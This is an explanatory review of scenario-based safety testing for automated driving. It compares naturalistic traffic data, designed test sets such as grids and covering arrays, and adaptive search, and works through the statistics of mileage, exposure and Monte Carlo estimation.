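# Scenario-based safety testing of automated driving: naturalistic data, designed test sets and adaptive search compared

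## How scenario-based testing works and how its methods are grouped

Scenario-based testing checks the safety of automated driving by putting a vehicle, or more often its software in a simulator, through chosen traffic situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. The vehicle has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Engineers also test simpler driver-assistance functions such as emergency braking this way, and they call whatever they are testing the system under test. Traffic can produce endlessly varied situations and a tester can run only a few of them, so most of the research concerns how to choose them.

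### Why road mileage cannot settle the question

The obvious alternative to scenario-based testing is to drive the cars in ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is based on 32,719 crash deaths in 2013 and the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

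Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through the mile without one. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of n clean miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would therefore produce n clean miles with probability Rⁿ. For confidence C, the tester needs that probability to drop to 1 − C, which gives

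n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 in 100 million, the top of the fraction is about −3.0 and the bottom is about −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. A shortcut for 95% confidence is to divide three by the failure rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and in 2016 no known fleet was that large.

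This is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the distance to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars. The human fatality rate is now lower than the one they used. The US road-safety agency NHTSA put it at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, as Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, which raises the failure-free distance to about 294 million miles.

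Kalra and Paddock's argument about test mileage is strongest for deaths. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to bound the injury rate. But cars do have injury crashes, and showing a 20% improvement would still take 161 million miles. The argument also doesn't rule out driving the longer distances. Three thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about five months, but a fleet that large is very probably already in public service, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof before release.

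Another objection is statistical. In a December 2025 thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety researchers, one participant pointed out that the calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven without incident. Engineers already have some confidence in a car before it drives those miles, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds. The participant conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence. Scenario tests are one possible source of that starting confidence.

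Most miles of driving are uneventful. Scenario-based testing saves effort by leaving out the parts of a journey where nothing significant happens, along with common situations too easy to be informative, as Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) describe in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*. Road driving yields an overall accident rate directly, while a scenario test assesses the vehicle in only one situation. Riedmaier and colleagues call the result for a single situation microscopic and a statement about overall safety macroscopic, and they count getting from the first to the second among the main difficulties of the approach. To do this, a tester needs to know each situation's exposure, which is how often it occurs per mile or hour of real traffic.

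### From a sentence to a runnable test

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) use a common definition of a scenario in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a systematic review of 86 papers. A scene is a snapshot of the road and the objects and people on it, and a scenario is the way several scenes develop one after another. Scenarios have no agreed length, but Riedmaier and colleagues say that in their experience one lasts about ten seconds.

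Engineers write scenarios down at different levels of detail. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023), in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, set out four, and a car that follows another is enough to illustrate all of them:

- A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language: a car follows another on a straight, dry road, and the car in front brakes.
- An abstract scenario states the same thing in a formal notation that software can read. It names two cars, places one behind the other in the same lane, and makes the front car brake, without fixing any numbers.
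- A logical scenario adds parameters, each with a range of values or a probability distribution.
- A concrete scenario picks one value for every parameter, so that a simulator can run it.

Many authors skip the abstract level, which was added after the other three. In the braking example, a logical scenario might plausibly have four parameters with ten values each.

| Parameter | Ten values |
|---|---|
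| Own speed (the car under test) | 12.5 to 35 m/s, in steps of 2.5 |
| Lead speed (the car in front) | 12.5 to 35 m/s, in steps of 2.5 |
| Gap between the two cars | 10 to 100 m, in steps of 10 |
| Deceleration of the lead car | 0.8 to 8 m/s², in steps of 0.8 |

Ten values for each of four parameters make 10,000 concrete scenarios. At ten seconds each, a simulator running in real time would finish them in about 28 hours. But the example leaves out the weather, the curve of the road, the reaction of a third car behind and much else. Six more parameters with ten values each would bring the count to 10 billion and the running time to more than 3,000 years.

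The operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, limits which of these scenarios matter. If the carmaker restricts the system to 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the three highest own speeds in the table fall outside the domain, which excludes 3,000 of the 10,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly defined the domain, though some indicated a rough scope such as highway driving.

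Testers also need a measure of danger, because most runs end without a crash and "no collision" doesn't distinguish a comfortable stop from a near miss. The usual measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another, *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calculates it by dividing the gap between the follower's front and the leader's rear by the difference between their speeds. A gap of 20 m that closes at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds. The formula applies only while the follower is faster.

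In one concrete scenario, the following car drives at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a lead car that is travelling at 20 m/s and starts braking at 4 m/s². The time-to-collision at the start is 4 seconds, but because the lead car is slowing, a following car that did nothing would hit it after about 2.2 seconds. Time-to-collision is therefore a proxy for danger, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the scenarios such a proxy selects may not exactly match those that are dangerous in reality. The outcome also depends on the system under test. If the following car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it never comes closer than about 11 m to the lead car, but if it starts the same braking after a second and a half, it crashes.

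The tester needs a test oracle, a rule for whether a run passed or failed. The simplest oracle here fails any run in which the cars touch. A stricter one might also fail runs in which time-to-collision falls below one second, and the two can give quite different failure counts from the same 10,000 runs. Some crashes give no information about the driving system because braking could not have prevented them. With own speed 35 m/s, lead speed 12.5 m/s and a gap of 10 m, for example, the cars would meet in less than half a second, too soon for any braking to prevent a crash. Counting such a run as a failure would hold the system responsible for starting conditions the tester chose.

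### Three families, by what picks the next test

One question is enough to sort most methods: what decides which scenario the tester runs next?

In naturalistic-data methods, testers base scenarios on recorded traffic or crash records. A tester might collect every case in a set of recordings where a driver was following a car that braked, and replay those cases in a simulator. Or the tester might use the cases to estimate how speeds, gaps and decelerations are distributed in real traffic, and then draw new scenarios from that distribution. As on the road, these scenarios will often involve gentle braking at a comfortable distance and very rarely an emergency stop at 10 m.

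In designed test sets, the tester chooses all the scenarios before the first run. They may be the full grid of 10,000. They may be a much smaller combinatorial set in which every pair of values from two different parameters appears in at least one test. Such a set needs at least 100 tests, because any two parameters have 100 possible pairs of values. Or they may be a random sample of, say, 500 scenarios, with every value in the table equally likely.

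Adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. An algorithm runs a first batch of scenarios, scores each run with a fitness function such as the smallest time-to-collision reached, and picks new scenarios similar to the ones that scored worst for safety. If short gaps combined with hard braking produced the closest calls, the search tries shorter gaps and harder braking until the system fails or the test budget runs out.

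Uniform random sampling belongs to the designed family because the tester fixes the parameter ranges and the number of runs beforehand, then draws the tests without using recordings of real traffic or earlier results. Researchers who propose a search algorithm commonly compare it with random tests from the same ranges, known as the random baseline. This compares adaptive search with only one designed method and does not show how the search would perform against a combinatorial set.

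Random sampling from a distribution estimated from traffic belongs with the naturalistic methods, because the recorded data determine which values come up and how often. Papers do not always make clear which kind of sampling they mean. The largest group of studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues consists of 45 papers that explore a logical scenario with parameters fixed during each run. Only 9 of them used realistic distributions, and the reviewers treated the rest as assuming that all values are equally likely.

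A tester can run a fixed list of scenarios in parallel on all available computers, because no run depends on another. An adaptive search has to wait for the results of each test or batch before choosing the next, so its advocates have to show that the better choice of tests makes up for the waiting.

### How the surveys divide the field

Survey authors have drawn the lines in other places, mostly because they were sorting by something else.

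Zhang and colleagues separate naive search, in which the samples are independent of each other, from guided search, in which each step uses the result of the previous one. Grids, combinatorial sets and random sampling are all naive, though the term doesn't imply that they are poor methods. Riedmaier and colleagues group methods by purpose. Testing-based selection tries to cover the range of possible scenarios, while falsification-based selection looks for a counterexample, a single scenario in which the system breaks its safety requirements. They note that neither can guarantee safety across the whole operational design domain. Only formal verification, a mathematical proof that the requirements always hold, could do that, and it does not yet scale to complex systems.

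Schütt and colleagues sort methods of acquiring scenarios into six kinds by their inputs and outputs. Generation creates scenarios with new content, such as a new sequence of manoeuvres. Alteration changes a value in one concrete scenario until the tester reaches some goal, and exploration does the same within the ranges of a logical scenario. Extraction searches recorded data for scenarios, experts write scenarios by hand, and aggregation groups similar concrete scenarios into a logical one. A plain grid and a learning algorithm can both count as exploration, because both start from a logical scenario and return concrete ones.

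Ding and colleagues group methods by the information they use. Data-driven methods use only collected data, adversarial methods use feedback from the vehicle under test, and knowledge-based methods use expert rules or other outside knowledge. A grid or a uniform random sample does not clearly fit any of these groups, because their survey covers the generation of dangerous scenarios. They define that task as making the expected risk as large as possible, which a grid does not do.

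| Survey | Naturalistic data | Designed test sets | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning from data sets; sampling from realistic distributions | Naive search | Guided search |
| Riedmaier and colleagues | Data-driven extraction; sampling from distributions | Sampling within ranges | Part of falsification-based selection |
| Schütt and colleagues | Extraction; part of generation | Exploration by fixed steps or random draws; experts | Exploration by optimisation; much of alteration |
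| Ding and colleagues | Data-driven generation | No class of its own, apart from expert rules | Adversarial generation |

"Adaptive" can describe either the traffic within a run or the way the next run is chosen. Wang, Ma and Lai (2024), in *A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation*, use it for traffic that reacts in real time to the car under test, and call traffic that follows a script "non-adaptive". Adaptive search, by contrast, concerns how the next run is chosen. In the braking example, a lead car that slows at 4 m/s² whatever happens behind it is non-adaptive in their sense, even if a search algorithm chose that value. If the lead car instead releases its brakes when it detects the follower getting close, it is adaptive in their sense, even in a grid of tests fixed in advance.

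Newer surveys group methods more by the technology they use. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into traditional methods and AI-assisted ones, which use large language models and other generative models. *Generating Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides methods into rule-based, data-driven and learning-based. These categories don't show how a method chooses the next test. A language model could turn police crash reports into scenarios, write a fixed list from a regulation, or propose a new scenario based on the outcome of the last one, and each use would belong to a different family.

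The three families are a convenient grouping, but many methods belong to more than one. Riedmaier and colleagues could not always assign a paper to a single class unambiguously, so they placed such papers by their main aspect. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses a combinatorial design for discrete parameters, such as the model of a car, and then optimises the continuous ones for each combination. Importance sampling, which draws rare dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to estimate the real-world rate, takes its probabilities from recorded traffic and often relies on a search to find the dangerous cases. Wang and colleagues describe a way of building a library of test scenarios that draws on all three families. It scores each scenario by its frequency in naturalistic driving data multiplied by its difficulty for a simplified model of the car, and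 uses an optimisation algorithm to find scenarios with high scores. Because the algorithm learns from the simplified model rather than the car to be tested, the finished library is a fixed set of tests for that car.

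## The case for recorded traffic data

Researchers who build tests from recorded traffic argue that a test result is evidence about safety only if the tester knows how often the tested situation occurs. For example, a driving system might crash in one of every thousand simulated runs of a situation that occurs every 10 miles, and in every run of another that occurs once in a billion miles. On the road, the first situation would cause a crash every 10,000 miles and the second would cause one every billion miles. An engineer who ranked the two faults by simulated failure rate would fix the second one first, even though it would cause far fewer crashes.

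Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, turn this into a calculation in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. For each scenario in the operational design domain, the tester multiplies its exposure by the probability that the system crashes in it and by the harm such a crash would do. The sum over all scenarios is the expected harm per mile or hour of driving, which an authority can compare with the figure for human drivers. Positive risk balance, one proposed standard for this comparison, requires automated driving to result in fewer injuries and deaths than a modern car driven by a person.

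*From the Lab to the Street* (2017), a University of Michigan report, applies the same reasoning to worst-case testing, in which the tester looks for the manoeuvres that a particular car handles worst. Because these differ between cars, the results can't support a standard government test, an estimate of expected safety or a fair insurance rate. The argument doesn't apply to testing done only to find and repair faults, which requires none of these.

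### Recording traffic and finding scenarios in it

The data come from sensors on cars, on drones or beside the road. A car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) can record anywhere it can drive, but fleets of such cars are expensive and their owners often keep the data private, according to *A Survey on Data-Driven Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing* (2022). Drones are cheaper. Several of the studies below use the highD dataset, which is based on drone video from six places on German motorways. Software extracted the paths of more than 100,000 vehicles from the video, with an average position error under 3 cm. But a drone watches only one stretch of road for a limited time, and fog or rain can spoil the video. Roadside sensors are also fixed to one spot. Researchers mounted 14 lidars and eight cameras on traffic lights and lamp posts at an intersection in Aschaffenburg,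 Germany.

In *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023) assumed, from expert judgement, that labelling a ten-second scenario costs €90 with drone data, €240 with roadside data and €740 with data from a car. At those prices, labelling 10,000 scenarios from cars would cost €7.4 million.

The next step is to find scenarios in hours of uneventful driving. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) uses rules to do this in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 9.1-second traffic recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. At each time step, the software tags every road user with labels such as "accelerating" or "turning left". It also tags pairs of road users, for example with "estimated collision" if their outlines would overlap within the next five seconds, assuming both keep their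 speed and rate of turn. Each scenario category is a combination of tags, and the software extracts scenarios by searching for that combination.

The search returned 215,090 scenarios in three categories. About 50% were left turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, 12% were vehicles passing close to a cyclist, and 38% were pedestrians crossing a lane on a collision course with a vehicle. Guo and colleagues checked 116 at random and found no mistakes, which puts the share of wrongly extracted scenarios below about 2.6% (three divided by 116) with 95% confidence. That check can't reveal scenarios the rules missed, so they also ran 30 simulations with known events, and the rules found every case. The 215,090 scenarios do not give an exposure, however, because they come from separate nine-second clips, and Op den Camp and de Gelder derive exposure from continuous recordings over many kilometres.

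Rules find only the patterns their writers thought of, while clustering algorithms, which sort recordings by similarity without labels, can in principle find others. The evidence so far favours rules, at least on motorways. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) hand-marked 119 moments when drivers in the highD data changed speed or lane. Their rules found 109 of these moments and raised 38 false alarms. A neural network that clustered short snippets of driving found 86 and raised 199 false alarms. The researchers attribute the network's weaker results to the data, since most motorway vehicles barely change their motion and the network would need far larger and more varied recordings.

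Anomaly detection is simpler. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, software flags any event beyond a set threshold, such as extreme acceleration, and experts then label the cause. It catches violent manoeuvres of any type but misses dangerous situations that a driver handled smoothly.

Newer tools are meant to make extraction routine. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that scores how dangerous each recorded scenario is, and demonstrates it on three public datasets in different formats. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes software that converts each frame of a vehicle's own video into a graph of objects and their relations, such as "car in front of car", and uses rules to search the sequence of graphs.

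### From recorded cases to a crash probability

After extracting scenarios from the recordings, the tester groups them into logical scenarios. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) sorted scenarios from the highD recordings into ten categories. They found 102,308 cases of following a car at a steady speed, 20,351 of following one that slows down, 2,992 cut-ins (another car moving into the lane just ahead) and 819 merges into an occupied lane. Since the recordings cover more than 40,000 km of driving, a car on these motorways met a cut-in roughly every dozen kilometres, a rate known as the category's exposure.

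Letting an algorithm choose the categories is risky, because exposure depends on which cases it counts together. Roßberg and colleagues tested this by adding a distant car that affected no other vehicle to copies of recorded lane changes. A sensible grouping would put each copy with its original, but their network did so for only 6.8% of the copies. When they also trained it to recognise the type of manoeuvre and which neighbouring cars mattered, the share rose to 56.8%, so it still separated many copies from their originals.

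Each recorded case then becomes a set of numbers. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, described 2,916 highD cut-ins by four parameters: the speed of the car under test, the speed of the car cutting in, its sideways speed, and the distance between the two cars. They fitted a joint probability distribution to these parameters. Fitting each one separately would be easier, but it assumes that they are independent. If drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds, separate distributions would produce too many fast cut-ins at short range.

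A common way to fit the joint distribution is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded case and averages the curves. Combinations near many recorded cases get a high probability, and combinations a little outside the data still get some. The tester can then draw as many new cut-ins as the computer can simulate, including some that are more dangerous than any in the recordings.

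The last step, plain Monte Carlo estimation, is to draw N cut-ins from the distribution, simulate each one, and count crashes:

crash probability per cut-in ≈ number of crashes / N.

Multiplied by the number of cut-ins per mile, this gives the rate of cut-in crashes per mile.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

For a rare event, N has to be very large. Treat each simulated mile as an independent trial that ends in a crash with probability p. After N miles, the standard error of the estimated crash rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), and 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If the tester wants an error of at most 30% of p, then

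1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) = 0.3p.

For rare crashes 1 − p is practically 1, so solving for N gives

N = 1.96² / (0.3² × p) ≈ 42.7 / p.

Glasmacher and colleagues use the same formula, known as Cochran's, to decide how many generated scenarios a person should check by hand. At three crashes per million miles, the formula gives about 14 million simulated miles for an error of 30%. The tester should expect to see 42.7 crashes at that error, whatever the crash rate. Halving the error to 15% takes four times as many, about 171. An error of 20% takes 96 crashes, the same as the number of deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for that margin.

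Simulation requires just as many miles but can cover them faster. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 14 million miles is about 65 years of driving, and a thousand simulators running in real time would finish in a little over three weeks. Simulating only the scenarios being tested saves more time. If a cut-in lasts ten seconds and occurs every 10 miles, cut-ins take up a sixtieth of the driving time at 60 miles per hour. The tester still needs about 43 crashes, so researchers have looked for ways to produce crashes faster and also estimate how often they would happen on real roads. The main methods are importance sampling and simulated traffic that behaves like recorded traffic.

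### Too few extreme cases

The 30% margin covers only sampling error and is calculated as if the fitted distribution were correct. But a competent driving system crashes only at the edges of that distribution, where there are hardly any recorded cases. De Gelder and colleagues fitted their cut-in data a second time with normalizing flows, in which a neural network reshapes a standard bell curve to match the data. They then estimated the crash probability of the same model of a careful driver under both distributions. The estimate was roughly 40 times as high with kernel density estimation as with normalizing flows.

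Normalizing flows described ordinary cut-ins better than kernel density estimation did. For extreme cut-ins, kernel density estimation did better with 40% of the data or less, and the two methods were about equal with more. Kernel density estimation tends to put too much probability at the edges, and normalizing flows may put too little there, but nobody can tell which estimate is closer without a known true value. The kernel density estimate barely changed when the researchers repeated the calculation on the full dataset, so a tester who used only that method would get a stable number and no sign that the two methods disagree.

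*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) finds the same weakness in models of how human drivers move. When the common types of model were checked against highD, they had significant errors at probabilities of one in 100 million and below, the range that matters for safety.

One reply is to collect data from far more cars. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues for recording data in customers' cars, because some events, such as an emergency reaction by the system or a driver suddenly taking over, happen only there. Another is to calculate the risk with several distributions and use the highest estimate. If a system is acceptable even under the estimate that is 40 times higher, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision, although the true risk could be higher still.

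### Crash records as a second source

Crash databases contain many of the extreme cases that ordinary recordings lack. Zhang and colleagues list German, Chinese, Korean and US databases among those that researchers have used to find scenarios. *Categorizing Data-Driven Methods for Test Scenario Generation to Assess Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a review of 64 studies, found that real driving and police crash data were the most common inputs. It recommends adding scenario fusion, which merges scenarios from different sources to cover more of the operational design domain.

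The 2022 survey of data-driven methods notes that crash reports can leave out essential details, and that most researchers can't get access to some of the best databases. The larger problem is that crash records omit the times a situation ended well, so they can't give a crash rate on their own. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction for automated cars, contrasting raw incident reports with Kusano and colleagues' study of Waymo, which related crashes to 7.14 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. Even with the miles known, a comparison with human drivers depends on matching the places, road types and conditions. Total mileage also gives a crash rate only for the whole system, and a tester who wants to know the risk in one kind of situation needs to know how often that situation arises.

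Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, built tests from the crash reports that NHTSA requires for automated cars. From 2,295 crashes, they dropped those with redacted descriptions and kept only those in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. This left 235 crashes. They sorted these by road type, each vehicle's movement and whether there were roadworks, and found only 14 of the 25 combinations they allowed. A clustering algorithm divided the crashes into 20 groups, and a language model wrote one test for each group by rewriting the crash description, turning it into simulator settings, and adjusting the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

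In 17 of the 20 tests, the result matched the road type, movements and roadworks of its group. Four tests ended in a collision straight away, and the adjustment step brought the vehicles closer in 14 of the other 16. The system under test, a simple rule for following other cars, kept a safe distance from vehicles going straight, but it often hit cones at roadworks and had side collisions in turns.

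These faults are useful to know about, but the tests can't show how much each one matters. Of the 235 crashes, 104 involved two vehicles going straight at an intersection without roadworks, which may be a dangerous situation or just a common one. The clustering also changes the proportions, so roadworks appear in 9 of the 235 records but in 3 of the 20 tests. Where a record had no useful detail or described something the simulator couldn't reproduce, the language model wrote a plausible alternative, so some of the tests are only loosely based on real crashes. Crash-derived scenarios can also serve as starting points for an adaptive search, which doesn't need to know how often those situations occur in traffic.

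### Data tied to a place and a date

Exposure measured in one city may be wrong in another. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) compares about 120 hours of recorded driving from Boston with a similar amount from Singapore. The Singapore data contain more kinds of situation, but the Boston data contain about a quarter more cases with a vehicle ahead (24,571 against 19,539) and more approaches to crossings. A tester who used Boston frequencies in Singapore would overweight some risks and underweight others. Traffic also changes over time, for example when electric scooters arrive.

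Op den Camp and de Gelder accept that individual databases cover limited areas, and they propose connecting them. Two European research projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, are building a common interface that lets testers search several scenario databases at once, and SYNERGIES is adding measures of how representative the combined results are. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020), also from TNO, proposes that companies upload detailed driving data after approval, so that later tests reflect changes in traffic over time. Both remedies would take time. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024), from a research project called AVEAS, concludes that only a long-term, international effort could collect enough data to validate cars that need no human driver in complex surroundings.

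### How much data is enough

A situation that nobody recorded has no exposure figure, so the calculation treats it as if it never happens. Even recorded situations can be left out. In the highD study, the ten categories of de Gelder and colleagues covered only about 75% of the recorded time. The gap was harmless, because no other vehicle was doing anything on their list during the remaining time, and adding a "no vehicle ahead" category would have closed it. But comparing the categories with the recordings can't reveal situations that the recordings lack.

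Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much recording is enough. An early attempt, *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017), proposed a statistical method and applied it to car-following. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must collect to own every kind. They treated scenarios as the coupons and scenario categories as the kinds. To allow for categories not yet seen, they added an imaginary one with a chosen frequency and simulated how many scenarios it takes to see every category, including the imaginary one, with 95% certainty.

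For a category as rare as 1 in 100,000 scenarios, the researchers needed about 300,000 scenarios. Dividing three by the category's frequency, the shortcut for failure-free miles, gives the same number. For more common categories, the number needed depended on how finely they divided the data. At a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253, because a finer division creates additional rare categories. They know of no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

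Their figures illustrate a method more than they measure how much data is needed. They had balanced the data to contain equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping, so the category frequencies differ from those in real traffic. A frequency of one in 100,000 is also not very rare. If a car goes through one scenario every ten seconds, it meets such a category about once every 280 hours of driving, whereas fatal crashes in the US occur about once every 100 million miles. Seeing a category once also gives little information about how often it occurs.

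Glasmacher and colleagues estimated how complete their traffic data were by tracking how much new scenarios added. They plotted 13,599 scenarios from drone recordings on a chart by a road user's speed on entering and on leaving. They then drew a small ellipse around each point and measured the area the ellipses covered together. That area grew more and more slowly as they added scenarios, and from the shape of the curve they estimated that the data covered 81.5% of the area they would eventually reach. This estimate is valid only if future recordings resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover a kind of event that has never happened at the recorded sites.

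The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said they continuously add road data to their scenario collections, but reported no established method for deciding when a collection covers enough.

### Human drivers around an automated car

Nearly all the recordings show human drivers in traffic with other human drivers. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier TNO risk estimate for basing exposure on experienced human drivers on a set route, because the situations a car meets depend partly on how it drives. An automated car that leaves a long gap in front gives other drivers more room to cut in, so a cut-in rate measured around human drivers would probably be too low for it. An automated car that slows early for traffic ahead might need to brake hard less often than the recorded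 drivers did. Other drivers may also treat a car differently once they recognise it as automated.

The natural reply is to measure exposure around the automated car itself, using the same uploaded driving data that would keep the databases current. This is easy for frequent situations. By the Monte Carlo formula, a prototype needs only about 430 miles to measure the rate of a situation that occurs every 10 miles to within 30%. For a situation that occurs every 10,000 miles, it needs 430,000 miles, which a modest test fleet can manage. For one that occurs every 10 million miles, it needs 430 million, more than the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical before release.

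## The case for designed test sets

A tester can lay out scenarios by a fixed rule without knowing how often any of them occurs in traffic. The aim is to be able to state which combinations of listed conditions the system has and has not been tested on. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards caused by a system's limited abilities rather than by faults, requires test scenarios that represent the operational design domain. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues argue in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that recorded data can supply realistic scenarios and optimisation dangerous ones, but that only a systematic combination of scenario elements has the potential to meet this requirement.

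Fixing the tests in advance also makes results comparable, unlike those of a worst-case search. The tester can run the same scenarios on two cars, or on two versions of a car's software, and see which results differ. An auditor can rerun the tests, or check the list for omissions without running anything.

### Grids and samples

The full grid is the simplest design, and running all 10,000 tests in the braking example gives the result at every grid point. But the number of tests grows quickly with each added parameter, and a small grid covers each parameter poorly. With about 100 tests for four parameters, a grid can include only three values of each (3⁴ = 81).

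With uniform random sampling, the number of tests needed for a given statistical bound does not grow with the number of parameters. If 500 random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails in less than 0.6% of the parameter space (three divided by 500). The 0.6% is a share of the parameter ranges the tester chose, not of real traffic. Random tests also cluster in some parts of the space and leave gaps in others.

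Latin hypercube sampling spreads tests evenly across the range of each parameter, but not necessarily across combinations of parameters. The tester divides each range into as many slices as there are tests and puts exactly one test in each slice. A hundred tests of the braking scenario would have 100 different distances between the cars, one in each 0.9 m slice from 10 to 100 m, and 100 different values of every other parameter. If the tester divides two of the ranges into ten bands each, there are 100 pairs of bands. An ordinary Latin hypercube of 100 tests covers about 67% of those pairs on average, only slightly more than the 63% that uniform random sampling covers.

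Quasi-random sampling uses a formula that puts each new test into an empty part of the range. For the distance between the cars, one common formula gives 55 m, then 32.5 and 77.5 m, then 21.25, 66.25, 43.75 and 88.75 m. The ranges of the other parameters are divided into thirds, fifths and sevenths so that the tests do not line up. The tester can stop at any point and continue later without breaking the pattern, and anyone can regenerate the same list.

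These sampling methods suit continuous parameters such as speed, but they are less useful for discrete ones, such as whether a vehicle is a car or a truck, which have no intermediate values. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for programming simulated driving situations, therefore measures coverage of continuous parameters by how large an area the tests leave empty, and coverage of discrete parameters by which combinations of values the tests include.

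### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. With t = 2 it covers all pairs of values, and with t = 3 all triples. It needs fewer tests than trying every full combination because each test covers many smaller combinations at once. A braking test with four parameters, for example, covers six pairs and four triples.

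A three-way array for the braking example numbers each parameter's values from 0 to 9 and contains all 1,000 combinations of own speed, lead speed and gap. The deceleration in each test is the last digit of the other three numbers' sum. Any three of the numbers then determine the fourth, so each combination of values for any three parameters appears exactly once. Pairwise coverage takes only 100 tests, but an array that small is much harder to find. Euler conjectured in the 18th century that none existed for ten values, and mathematicians did not find one until 1959.

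The table gives the chance that a test set includes a case that triggers a failure occurring only at exact values of two, three or four parameters, assuming every such combination is equally likely to be the faulty one.

| Exact values needed | 100 pairwise tests | 100 random tests | 1,000 three-way tests | 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 63% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Three | 10% | 9.5% | 100% | 63% |
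| Four | 1% | 1% | 10% | 9.5% |

A random test has a 99 in 100 chance of missing a given pair, so the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one covers it. The tester would need about 640 random tests to bring the expected number of missing pairs down to one of the example's 600. A pairwise set has a large advantage over random tests for failures that need two values and almost none for failures that need three. If a failure might need three exact values, the tester needs the 1,000-test set.

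The advantage also shrinks when a failure occupies a region instead of a single point, as most braking failures probably do. Suppose the car crashes whenever the gap is 20 m or less and the lead car brakes at 6.4 m/s² or more. Six of the 100 pairs of gap and deceleration meet those conditions, so 100 random tests have a 99.8% chance of including at least one. Covering arrays help most with narrow faults, such as a software branch that runs only for one type of vehicle in one kind of weather.

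With many parameters, tidy arithmetic is rarely available, and finding the smallest pairwise set is an NP-complete problem, as *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* explains, which means that nobody knows a method that solves large cases quickly. Testers use generators that aim for a small set instead. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, extended one such method from pairs to any t. For pairwise coverage of the braking example, the generator works as follows:

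1. It lists all 100 combinations of own speed and lead speed.
2. It adds a gap to each test, choosing the value that covers the most pairs not yet covered.
3. If any pairs with the gap are still missing, it adds new tests that contain them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the deceleration.

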